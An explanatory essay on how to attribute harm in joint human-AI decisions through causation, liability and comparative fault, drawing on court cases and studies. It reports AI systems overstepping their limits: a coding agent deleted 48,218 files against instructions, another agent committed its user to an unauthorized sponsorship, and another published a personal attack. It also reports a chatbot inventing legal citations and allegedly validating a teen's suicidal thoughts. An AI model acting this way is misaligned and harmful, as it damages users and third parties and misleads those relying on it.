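# How much of a bad outcome in joint human and AI decisions is the AI's doing

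## What does it mean to say that the AI did part of the harm?

A joint decision is any decision or action to which both a person and an AI system contribute, whichever of them acts last. When a joint decision ends badly, two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about the AI's part in the harm, because they mean different things by "part". Several disciplines have worked on how to determine how much of the harm came from the AI. Tort law, which lets an injured person claim compensation from a wrongdoer, has rules about cause and fault. Statisticians and computer scientists estimate what would have happened otherwise, and psychologists run experiments on how people respond to automated advice.

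### Who does what in a joint decision

In the most familiar arrangement, the AI advises and a person decides. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a test of this by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the system credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The radiologists made all the final ratings themselves. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

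In other cases, the AI acts and a person supervises. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a crash in San Antonio in February 2024. A system called BlueCruise was steering a Ford and holding its speed at about 75 miles per hour when the car hit a stationary Honda and killed the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but was looking at the infotainment screen. Neither the driver nor the system braked or swerved before the impact.

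A person can also set a goal and leave the AI to choose the steps. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026) reports on a developer who asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to copy some files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The test area contained 614 folders that were really pointers to the developer's working files. While clearing up, the agent followed the pointers and deleted 48,218 of those working files in under two minutes, against the developer's instructions.

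There are no sharp lines between these arrangements. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) divides the same range into five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver whom the agent consults only at risky moments nominally makes the decision at those moments, but the paper lists keeping such approvals meaningful as an open problem. So we can't infer much about how much a person contributed from the fact that they made the final decision, or could have made it.

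### Five questions that people run together

"The AI did part of it" can be an answer to at least five questions: whether the AI was a cause of the harm, how much it contributed, whether anyone was at fault, who pays, and whom people blame. The answers to these questions need not agree.

In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) set a low threshold for causation. Something meets it if it was *a* cause of the outcome, even if it was not the only or most important one. An AI system can meet it, just as a storm or an earthquake can. On their account, being a cause is necessary for legal liability and moral responsibility, but people easily forget that it is not sufficient for either. Porter and colleagues note that NHS England has advised people who investigate patient safety incidents not to use the word "cause" at all, because of its association with blame.

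A threshold does not measure how much the AI contributed to the harm. The simplest measure is the marginal contribution, which is the harm that occurs with the AI minus the harm that would occur under some chosen alternative. It is negative if the AI prevents more harm than it adds. It differs from a share of the total harm, which requires a further rule for dividing a joint result, such as the Shapley value from game theory.

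Fault concerns conduct, so it matters here to separate the model's behaviour from what people and companies did. Porter and colleagues mark the difference with an asterisk, writing decisions\*, actions\* and omissions\* for the outputs of an AI system and keeping the plain words for humans and institutions. The human roles are the developer, who builds a model, the deployer, who offers it in a product or service, and the user, who operates it. One company may fill two of these roles. A model can err even when nobody was careless, since no diagnostic tool is right every time, and a deployer can be careless without any harm resulting.

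The second crash in the NTSB's report shows the difference between what the system, the user and the manufacturer each did. In March 2024 another Ford under BlueCruise, travelling at 72 miles per hour through a 45-mile-per-hour work zone in Philadelphia, hit two stopped cars and killed both their drivers. The system did not brake. The NTSB thought a stationary car ahead, at night and at highway speed, was probably beyond what the car's collision avoidance could handle. It gave as the probable cause the driver's failure to respond because of alcohol and distraction, likely from a phone. It attributed the distraction to her over-reliance on the automation and misuse of it. Ford let drivers switch off automatic emergency braking and set the cruise control as much as 20 miles per hour over the limit. *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*, an article on the site CarComplaints,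 quotes the NTSB's finding that Ford's "inadequate integration" of speed management with the automation also contributed. It is true that the AI failed to stop, but that description leaves out most of what the investigators thought worth correcting.

The law decides who pays for a harm, and it cannot make the AI pay, because the AI is not a legal person and has no money. Whoever pays need not be at fault. An employer, for example, may have to pay for an employee's carelessness without having been careless. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since January 1, 2026 according to the law firm Baker Botts, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. The statute therefore removes one defense against paying but does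 not settle whether the AI was a cause.

Blame is a judgment people make, and it can be measured. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave participants a story in which a user asks an AI to make money and the AI does so by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated the user and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100. They gave the AI 80 for causality and 78 for blame, and the user 42 and 45. When the user explicitly ordered the hacking, the ratings reversed, and the user got 87 for blame and the AI 47. For this second version, participants also rated how likely the loss would have been without each party, and their ratings for the user and the AI did not differ significantly. They apparently saw the theft as depending on both to about the same degree, but still blamed the user nearly twice as much. When another version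 included the developer, participants lowered the user's causality rating but not the AI's, which suggests that such ratings are not shares of a fixed total.

People also blame parties that cannot bear fault. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 199 Americans act as mock jurors in cases of accidental harm involving generative AI, and 36% assigned some of the legal fault to the AI system itself. After learning that the system could not bear fault, these jurors often moved some of it to the user or the victim rather than to the company that deployed the AI. In other cases, the person closest to the AI gets nearly all the blame. Porter and colleagues cite the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent, but there were also well-documented engineering failures, and only the driver was held criminally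 liable. They fear the same for clinicians who act on a wrong AI recommendation. Reddit replies to the developer who lost 48,218 files mostly faulted him for neglecting basic development practice, according to a bot's summary.

### An invented example

A hypothetical example illustrates the causal questions. In it, 1,000 scans each contain a cancer. An AI system flags 900 of them and wrongly clears the other 100. The AI only advises, and a doctor makes the final decision on every scan. The harm is a missed cancer.

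| | The 900 scans the AI flags | The 100 scans the AI wrongly clears | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers a doctor alone misses | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Cancers a doctor with the AI misses | 50 | 60 | 110 |

With the AI, total misses fall from 150 to 110, but on the 100 scans where the AI is wrong, they double from 30 to 60. A hospital manager will naturally cite the first result and a patient's lawyer the second. Those 100 scans are also harder than the rest for a doctor working alone, who misses 30 of them and 120 of the other 900. The example includes no healthy patients, so it doesn't account for false alarms.

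### But for the AI, compared with what?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains that the law usually starts with the but-for test. Under this test, the defendant's act is a but-for cause of the harm if the victim would not have suffered the harm without it. The test relies on a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if one thing had been different and events had followed from there.

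When we imagine a joint decision without the AI's advice, the doctor's response must be among the things "left to follow". Without the AI, the doctor behaves differently, perhaps reading more slowly and looking again at a faint shadow. If we removed the advice but held the doctor's final answer fixed, the advice would never make any difference, and every harm would count as the doctor's alone.

The AI's wrong clearance of a scan, the doctor's acceptance of it and the hospital's decision to drop a second reader can all be but-for causes of the same missed cancer, so the but-for test cannot divide the harm among them. The test can also miss causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) describes a terminally ill patient who dies of an accidental morphine overdose. Nearly everyone agrees that the morphine caused her death, even though the illness would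 have killed her anyway. Something similar can happen with scans. Suppose a doctor at the end of a long shift barely looks at an image because the AI has cleared it, and misses a tumour that they would also have overlooked unaided. The clearance led to the miss, but it is not a but-for cause. Philosophers have argued over such cases for decades, and another entry in the encyclopedia, *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), reports that the debate has cast doubt on every simple analysis of causation in terms of counterfactuals. Courts make exceptions to the but-for test for some of these cases, and they use a separate test, proximate cause, to limit which consequences a defendant is liable for.

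Even where the but-for test works well, "had the AI not done this" is incomplete without a baseline, which is what the AI or someone else would have done instead. The entry on the metaphysics of causation gives the example of Paul, who smokes a pack of cigarettes a day and develops lung cancer. His smoking a pack a day seems to have caused the cancer if the baseline is not smoking, but not if the baseline is two packs a day.

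On the 100 scans that the AI wrongly clears, the doctor misses 60 cancers with the AI and 30 without it, so the AI's marginal contribution compared with no AI is 30 extra misses. The baseline could instead be an AI that correctly flags those 100 cancers. Correct flags cut the doctor's misses from 120 to 50 on the other 900 scans, so they would presumably help here too, leaving fewer than 30 misses. Against that baseline, the wrong clearances account for more than 30 extra misses. How many more depends on how much correct flags would help on these harder scans, which the table doesn't show. Another model that makes different errors would give a third baseline.

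Which of these baselines is right depends on the question. A hospital wondering whether to switch the system off should compare it with no AI. A patient who says the product was defective has more reason to compare it with a product that worked. Using a figure from one comparison in an argument about the other can mislead, and published results make this mistake easy to make. For instance, the steep drops in the mammography experiment are differences between how radiologists did with wrong suggestions and with right ones. They cannot show how the same radiologists would have done on those mammograms with no suggestion.

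### One patient and an average over many

The 30 extra misses are a difference between two totals, but a lawsuit is usually about one person. If the AI cleared a patient's scan and the doctor working with it then missed her cancer, she is one of the 60. The table shows that doctors alone also miss some of these hundred cancers, but not whether a doctor alone would have missed hers.

*Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of question. The first is what an intervention tends to do, which a good experiment can answer fairly directly. The second is whether an earlier exposure caused an outcome that has already occurred in a particular case. The paper's example is a lawsuit by more than three thousand women who said that Lipitor, a cholesterol drug made by Pfizer, had given them diabetes. Each woman was known to have taken the drug and become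 ill, but no further observation of her could simply reveal whether the drug had caused the illness. The women had to establish both that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had done so in the individual cases. The court held that they had not shown the general claim for doses of 10, 20 and 40 milligrams. It was willing to consider that claim for 80 milligrams, but found that the women had not established that Lipitor caused the diabetes in the two test cases.

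Evidence about groups is still the main evidence anyone has, but *The Probability of Causation* (2017) calls its relevance to an individual case "at best indirect". With the scans, for example, the same table could have come about in different ways. The AI's wrong clearances may have turned exactly 30 finds into misses and changed nothing else. Or they may have turned more than 30 finds into misses, while a few doctors who would otherwise have overlooked a cancer distrusted the clearance, looked harder and found it. These two possibilities imply different chances that this patient's cancer would have been found without the AI, which statisticians call the probability of necessity.

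## When does the law treat AI advice as a cause of the harm?

If a doctor misses a patient's cancer after an AI has cleared her scan, and she sues for negligence in an American court, she has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her injury. To prove causation, she must establish both factual cause and proximate cause. Factual cause is whether the breach made a difference to what happened. Proximate cause is the legal limit on which consequences of wrongful conduct a defendant is liable for. Both are yes-or-no questions, so she does not have to show how much of the miss was the AI's doing. Dividing the fault into percentages comes afterwards.

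The defendant is always a person or a company, so the court considers whether their conduct, and not just the AI's output, caused the harm. Suppose the developer tested the system carelessly, and careful testing would have cut the wrong clearances from 100 to 80 without creating new ones. Then 80 of the 100 patients would have been wrongly cleared even by a carefully tested system. The AI's error may have caused some of their missed cancers, but the developer's carelessness did not. A patient can avoid part of this difficulty by suing in strict product liability, where she has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless.

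### Factual cause

For the first step, courts mostly use the but-for test, which section 26 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts also adopts. The Restatement is a summary of American tort law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, and courts often follow it but don't have to. Section 27 makes an exception for harms with more than one sufficient cause. The usual example is two fires that merge and burn down a house that either would have burned down alone. Neither fire is a but-for cause, but excusing both of the people who carelessly started them would be absurd, so section 27 treats each fire as a cause.

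The same problem could arise in a hospital that calls patients back only if an AI and a doctor, reading separately, both flag the scan. If both miss a tumour, the developer can truthfully say that the doctor's miss would have sent the patient home anyway, and the doctor can say the same about the AI's. If both misses resulted from carelessness, both are causes under section 27.

The exception is less useful when the AI advises, because the doctor's error then usually depends on the AI's. For example, a tired doctor might skim a scan because the AI has cleared it, and miss a tumour they would also have missed without the AI. To establish that the clearance and the tiredness were each enough to cause the miss, the patient's lawyer would have to show that a rested doctor would also have skimmed the scan after the AI cleared it, which seems very hard to prove about a single scan.

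In California, where families have brought many of the chatbot cases, jurors apply a different test. They have to decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning that a reasonable person would consider it to have contributed and that its role was more than remote or trivial. It need not be the only cause. The standard jury instruction has an optional final sentence, under which conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. Judges can leave this sentence out when several independent causes would each have been enough to produce the harm.

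Despite its name, the substantial factor test doesn't require jurors to measure how much the AI contributed. In *Viner v. Sweet* (2003), the California Supreme Court treated it as including the but-for test while also covering cases like the two fires. The wording can still affect a verdict. In *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), a case about a 12-year-old boy who drowned, the jury found that the defendants were negligent but that their negligence was not a "proximate cause" of his death. The California Supreme Court disapproved of the instruction behind that verdict, partly because "proximate" could lead jurors to look for whatever was nearest to the death in time or space. In a joint decision, the nearest cause is usually the person who acted last.

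### Which consequences the defendant answers for

Courts have traditionally settled proximate cause by asking whether the harm was foreseeable. Section 29 of the Restatement (Third) has a more definite rule, the risk standard, under which a defendant is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. In one of its illustrations, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a nine-year-old, who drops it and breaks her toe. Handing her the loaded gun was careless because she might shoot someone. The broken toe did not result from that risk, so that carelessness does not make the hunter liable for it.

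In most negligence cases, foreseeability and the risk standard give the same result. The advantage of the risk standard is that we know to compare the harm with the risks that made the conduct careless. For example, a hospital may be careless to use an untested AI to read scans because the AI could lead doctors to miss cancers. A missed cancer is plainly within that risk.

The company that supplied the AI will often argue that the doctor's later decision was a superseding cause, meaning a later act that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. Tort law has never treated every later human decision this way. If it did, AI advice could never be a legal cause of harm, because an adviser by definition doesn't make the decision. A driver who carelessly runs someone over is generally also liable for ordinary medical mistakes in treating the injuries, because poor treatment is one of the risks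 of putting a person in hospital. Section 34 of the Restatement applies the risk standard to later acts in general. One reason to test a diagnostic AI carefully is that doctors may believe it when it is wrong, so a doctor's mistaken trust in it can hardly be a superseding cause. This reasoning wouldn't cover a doctor who saw the tumour and deliberately hid it.

### A lawyer who relied on invented cases

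In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline in a federal court in New York over a knee injury. When the airline moved to dismiss the suit, the passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. In June 2023 the judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. The ruling was about lawyers' professional duties, and OpenAI was not a party, so the judge did not need to decide whether ChatGPT was a legal cause of anything. But the case is still useful for trying out the two steps.

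Whether ChatGPT was a factual cause depends on which harm we mean. It was a but-for cause of the time the airline's lawyers and the court wasted looking for decisions that didn't exist, since without ChatGPT the invented citations would not have been in the brief. It was probably not a but-for cause of the passenger losing his case. The judge dismissed the case because the passenger had sued too late, and an honest brief would probably not have saved it.

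At the second step, the lawyers' failure to check the citations may be a superseding cause. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, compares the lawyers to a physician who follows a radiologist's reading. Professionals have to question advice that is obviously wrong, but they cannot judge it properly if the adviser conceals how uncertain it is. Yao would therefore decide the case by what the lawyers saw on the screen. If the interface presented made-up court decisions as retrieved ones, with no sources and no prompt to verify them, the developer may be liable for negligent misrepresentation, which is carelessly supplying false information for someone else's guidance. If the interface labelled the citations as unverified and the lawyers ignored the label, the lawyers are primarily responsible.

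Part of this comes from cases about prescription drugs, where an adequate warning to the doctor can discharge the manufacturer's duty to warn the patient. By the same reasoning, a developer might protect itself by telling the hospital that its system misses one cancer in ten. That defense would be based on duty, and it could succeed even if doctors trusted the system as much as before. Yao concedes that people may get used to confirmation prompts and that displays of uncertainty may overload them. Only experiments can measure how often people follow wrong advice.

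Timing also matters in *Mata*. The airline's lawyers pointed out in March 2023 that they could not find the cases, but the passenger's lawyers kept defending them for weeks. One of the passenger's lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and been told that it was. The judge wrote that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem early on. ChatGPT contributed a great deal to the first brief but much less to the decision to stand by the cases after the airline's warning, so a court could more easily treat that decision as a superseding cause.

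### An agent that exceeded its instructions

In the next case, the AI made a deal itself instead of advising a person. According to a *New York Times* report that Yao retells, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay. The organizers threatened to bar him from the event, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

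Whether Heyneman ever owed the 24,000 francs is a question for contract law. In tort law, his loss is at most what he actually paid. It could be less, because he wanted to go to Davos, and an agent that had kept to its instructions might have found him a way in that also cost money. In that case, his loss is only what he paid beyond that cost.

Proximate cause is less of a problem. An agent that can make financial commitments needs a spending cap or a confirmation step because it may commit its user to something the user doesn't want. An unwanted sponsorship is that kind of harm, so it would be strange for Heyneman to lose because it was too remote. He might well lose on other grounds, since the Restatement's risk standard is written for physical and emotional harm, and courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses.

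Yao reaches a similar result in more steps. The paper sorts human-AI interactions into three types: using the AI as a pure tool, planning collaboratively with it, and "autonomous drift". It then divides collaborative planning by whether the AI carries out the person's goal or the person carries out the AI's recommendation.

| Interaction | Example | Existing rules Yao applies | Who is liable, according to Yao |
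|---|---|---|---|
| Pure tool: the person controls every step | A calculator | Product defects and warnings | The maker, if the tool is defective |
| Collaboration: the AI chooses the means to a person's goal | The Davos sponsorship | Independent contractors | The developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or approved the means |
| Collaboration: the person carries out the AI's recommendation | The brief in *Mata* | A professional's reliance on a consultant | The developer if the interface concealed uncertainty; the professional if it did not |
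| Autonomous drift: the AI departs from any goal the person gave it | A companion chatbot that starts encouraging self-harm | An employee on a "frolic" | The developer |

To place a harmful step in one of these types, a court would use the interaction log to check whether a person set an overall goal, whether a chain of subgoals or tool calls connects that goal to the harmful step, whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent took a high-risk step, such as an irreversible or legally consequential one, without confirmation. The sponsorship was unauthorized, but the agent chose it as a means of getting Heyneman into Davos, so Yao counts it as collaboration rather than drift.

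The log would certainly help, but the legal comparisons are weaker. Someone who hires an independent contractor usually isn't liable for the contractor's carelessness, and the injured party can sue the contractor instead, but nobody can sue an AI agent. The comparison may explain why the user shouldn't pay, but it doesn't by itself explain why the developer should, so Yao has to rely on the missing safeguards for that. The comparison with a "frolic" has the same gap. An employer isn't liable for an employee who abandons the job for private purposes, because the employee is then acting on their own account. An AI system can't act on its own account in this sense, so Yao's argument again depends on a claim about defective design. To win on that claim, the injured person would still have to show that a better design would have prevented the harm.

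### Does it matter that nobody could predict the output?

These comparisons reflect a worry about foreseeability. A developer cannot predict which false statement a model will produce in response to a new input, and a user cannot predict how an agent will pursue a loosely described goal. Yao argues that if neither could foresee how the harm would happen, proximate cause becomes a fiction that courts apply after the fact.

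The same paper illustrates this worry with a case from February 2026, when a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had written and published a personal attack on him after he rejected its contribution. Reportedly, the agent's operator had told it to find bugs, propose fixes, respond to activity on the site GitHub and blog about its work, and had not read the post before it was published. Probably nobody predicted that this agent would attack this man, but it isn't surprising that an agent with a blog and no one reviewing its posts eventually published something harmful about somebody.

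The legal scholar Anat Lior took this second view in a 2024 article, *Holding AI Accountable*. As Yao summarizes the argument, alignment failures are foreseeable as a class even when particular failures are not, and courts should assess foreseeability at that level. Yao accepts this as a reason to impose a duty of care, but objects that it doesn't help a court allocate fault among several parties. That is true, but the purpose of proximate cause is to determine whether a defendant is liable for the harm at all, and more than one defendant can be.

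Lior's view also fits ordinary negligence law, where the exact way a harm comes about usually need not be foreseeable. A better objection is that the description of the harm can become too general. If "the software does something harmful" is specific enough, every harm an AI causes is foreseeable and proximate cause no longer limits liability. The risk standard helps here because it describes the harm as the kind that the defendant's missing precaution should have prevented. A review step before publication is meant to catch false or abusive posts, such as the attack on the maintainer. If the agent had instead damaged the maintainer's computer, the missing review step would be a poor reason to hold anyone liable, although there might be other reasons.

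*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article in the *Journal of Tort Law*, goes further than Lior. It attributes the opacity of AI systems to developers, who often choose accuracy and efficiency over interpretability and predictability. It argues that a company shouldn't benefit from unpredictability it created, so courts should relax the foreseeability requirement in favor of injured people. They would do this mainly at the duty stage, by using clear categories instead of detailed inquiries to decide whether a duty existed. Judges usually decide duty, and a ruling against the plaintiff at that stage can end a case before a jury hears any evidence about cause. The article would keep detailed factual inquiries for breach and proximate cause, so that liability doesn't extend too far.

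Concentrating on duty makes sense, but the claim about choice is less convincing, at least for large language models. Yao describes interpreting neural networks as an open research problem, not yet reliable enough to use as evidence in court. If nobody knows how to build an equally capable model whose outputs are predictable in detail, then the developer can only choose whether to release an unpredictable model, and with what safeguards. That choice may well justify a duty of care, but an injured person who has to name a safer alternative design could not name a predictable model, because nobody has built one.

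California's AB 316, the 2025 bill that became section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, bars one version of the unpredictability defense, the claim that the AI acted autonomously. The AI's own behavior therefore cannot serve as the superseding cause. A company can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable because no reasonable company would have expected an agent to do such a thing, so the dispute between Lior and Yao is still open in California. It can also argue that the harm would have happened anyway.

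### Suicide after chatbot use

The hardest cases are those in which the user dies by suicide. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause when the defendant was merely negligent. Under the main exception, which a California appeals court explained in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), the defendant may be liable if the negligence caused a mental condition in which the person could not understand or control what they were doing. Courts have also held hospitals and jails liable for failing to protect people in their custody. The risk standard easily explains those custody cases, since suicide is one of the risks the hospital was supposed to protect the patient from.

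Adam Raine was 16 when he died in California in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their lawyers, Edelson PC (2026), argue that the model GPT-4o made Adam psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. The alleged dependence matters for both steps because it is a way the chatbot could have made a difference and a reason not to treat Adam's final decision as independent of the chatbot's influence.

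According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025), the parents added an allegation in October 2025 that OpenAI weakened its self-harm protections two months before Adam's death by revising the document that sets out how its models should behave. This gives the court a more precise baseline than a world without ChatGPT, namely the same chatbot under the earlier rules. A jury could consider what that chatbot would probably have replied at particular points in the conversations, but would still have to infer what Adam would then have done.

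The baseline also depends on the legal claim. The *First Amended Complaint* alleges defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The baseline is a safer ChatGPT for the design claims and the same ChatGPT with an adequate warning for the failure-to-warn claims. For the latter, the parents would also have to show that someone would have acted on the warning. The evidence could support one type of claim and not the other. For example, a warning to parents might have led the family to step in even if no change to the model's replies would have prevented the harm.

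OpenAI denies causation on several grounds. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company told the court the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause the death. Adam had told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), OpenAI also says that in his last weeks Adam said he had repeatedly reached out to people, including ones he trusted. Futurism quotes OpenAI as attributing the harm, "directly and proximately, in whole or in part", to Adam's misuse and unforeseeable use of the product.

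These arguments concern different legal questions. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to factual cause, but they don't settle it. In tort law, it is generally no defense that a less vulnerable teenager would not have been harmed. OpenAI needs the stronger claim that Adam would have died even without its alleged wrongdoing. His earlier thoughts make that claim more plausible, but they are equally consistent with his parents' account that the conversations led him to act on those thoughts.

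The argument that the use was unforeseeable is weaker, because OpenAI's own evidence counts against it. ChatGPT directed Adam to help more than 100 times, which shows that the company had thought about suicidal users. Its rules against using ChatGPT for self-harm also suggest this, since companies don't usually forbid uses they haven't considered. Under the risk standard, the parents can argue that suicide is the very risk the safeguards were meant to prevent. But the referrals also help OpenAI, as evidence that it took care and perhaps that better replies would have made no difference, given how many referrals Adam had already disregarded.

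The chat logs will be central, and the parties disagree about how to read them. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said that the original complaint used selected portions of the chats that needed more context, and that it had given the court the transcripts under seal. It added in December 2025 that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed. Even complete logs can't show what would have happened if the model had replied differently, because they record only what the user and the model wrote and, sometimes, what the user was thinking. AB 316 hardly affects the case, since OpenAI is blaming Adam's history and conduct, not the autonomy of its model.

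### The coordinated cases in California

*Raine* is now one of twelve suits that the San Francisco Superior Court brought together on February 3 as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, JCCP 5431 (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). OpenAI supported the coordination, while Adam's father and the plaintiff in one other case opposed it. The judge paused all twelve suits until a trial judge took over. By August the trial judge was Ethan Schulman, who approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe four more private suits from October that the organization behind them expects to join the group.

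None of these steps decided whether ChatGPT caused anyone's death. Early in 2026, Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* noted that the court in *Raine* had not resolved duty, defect or causation. On December 1, 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* still described the families as learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, an earlier case over a teenager's death, won't help the families much on causation. A federal judge in Florida let the product claims proceed in May 2025, but the parties settled before the court reached the merits.

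As in the Lipitor suit, the plaintiffs need to show both that the product can cause the harm and that it did so in each person's case. Coordination may help with the general claim, because the parties can gather that evidence once for everybody. The plaintiffs' petition claims that chatbots can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users, and cites research on how they may reinforce delusions. The individual claim still needs evidence specific to each person. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, told KQED that two words about flourishing occurred 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had led Mathias to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. The count is evidence of what Mathias was reading, but it cannot show how he would have fared without reading those words, and it has no bearing on Adam Raine's case.

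Whether the law treats AI advice as a cause can differ between two deaths that followed the same conversations. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after weeks in which ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. Her death is the subject of a California state case and his of a federal one. OpenAI wanted the federal case to give way to the state one, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 because he had "substantial doubt" that the state proceedings would resolve everything, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). A jury could find the conversations a factual cause of both deaths and still reach different conclusions about whether OpenAI is legally responsible for them, because the last act was a crime against a third person in one and the user's own suicide in the other.

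Bernard and Hendrix also report suits by eight state attorneys general, who mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. A state that sues over deceptive claims generally doesn't have to prove that the product caused a particular person's death, so a win would not establish that it did.

### Europe's presumptions about cause

European law deals with the difficulty of proof more directly. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, expressly covers software, including AI systems. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to write it into national law, and it applies to products that come onto the market or into service after that date. Liability is strict, so an injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. They still have to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but Article 10 lets a court presume some of these.

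If the injured person has proved that a product was defective, and the damage is typical of that kind of defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage. Some cases are so technically or scientifically complex that proof is excessively difficult, even after the manufacturer has disclosed evidence. In those cases, the court presumes a defect or a causal link if the injured person shows that it is likely. The directive's preamble cites the inner workings of an AI system as something an injured person should not have to explain. If a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence after a court order, the court presumes that its product was defective. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

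For the patient with the missed cancer, this could shift the burden of proving the baseline to the developer. If she proved that the AI was defective, the court would presume that the defect caused the miss unless the developer showed that the doctor would have missed the cancer anyway. Under Article 13, the doctor's own mistake would not reduce the developer's liability to her, because the doctor is a third party. But she would first have to prove the defect. The standard is the safety that people are entitled to expect, and they are not entitled to expect a diagnostic tool that never errs, so a system that wrongly clears 100 cancers in 1,000 is not defective just because it missed hers.

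The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to some property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so neither the Davos sponsorship nor the wasted legal work in *Mata* would qualify. It would cover the kind of harm suffered by a family in the Raines' position, but they could face an argument about what the product is. According to the preamble, information is not a product, so the rules don't cover the contents of an e-book, for example. A chatbot is software, but its replies are also information, so a European court will have to decide whether a harmful conversation is a defect in the software or only content that the software delivered.

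## How do courts and jurors divide fault into percentages?

Most American states use comparative fault, a rule under which a jury that finds several parties wrongfully caused one injury usually has to assign each a percentage of the responsibility. These percentages are not reliable measurements of how much each party contributed, because an AI gets none. It is not a legal person, so whatever share jurors would have given it has to go to the people and companies in the case.

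### One $100,000 injury under different rules

Suppose a missed cancer costs a patient $100,000. The jury finds the doctor 60% at fault for rushing, the AI's developer 30% at fault for careless testing, and the patient 10% at fault for skipping a follow-up appointment. Under pure comparative fault, only the patient's own share of the fault reduces her award, so she can collect up to $90,000. Even if she had been 70% at fault, she could collect $30,000.

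Under contributory negligence, an older rule that a few states keep, she would get nothing, because any fault of her own bars her claim. Most states use a rule in between. Under a 50% bar, she recovers only if her share is below 50%, and under a 51% bar, only if it is below 51%. If the jury assigned her exactly half the fault, she would get $50,000 under a 51% bar and nothing under a 50% bar.

States also differ on what happens when a defendant cannot pay. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full $90,000 from either defendant, who must try to recover the other's share. Some states apply joint and several liability only to a defendant with most of the fault. Others spread the unpaid share over the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. A California court did this in *Ambriz v. Kress* (1983),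 which Nguyen and colleagues cite, when it made an injured driver who was partly at fault absorb some of a bankrupt defendant's share.

If the doctor has no money or insurance, the patient can collect only from the developer:

| Rule | The developer pays | The patient goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $30,000 | $70,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $90,000 | $10,000 |
| Joint and several liability only for a defendant with at least 51% of the fault | $30,000 | $70,000 |
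| Missing share spread in proportion to fault | $75,000 | $25,000 |

In the last row, the patient and the developer divide the doctor's 60% between them in a ratio of 10 to 30, which raises the developer's share to 75%. The jury's findings are the same in every row, so we can't tell from a payment how large a part jurors thought the developer played.

### What jurors weigh

Section 8 of the apportionment volume of the Restatement (Third) of Torts lists two factors for assigning shares. One is the nature of each party's conduct, including whether the party knew of the risk, was indifferent to it or intended the harm. The other is the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm. A percentage therefore reflects both fault and cause, with no formula for combining them.

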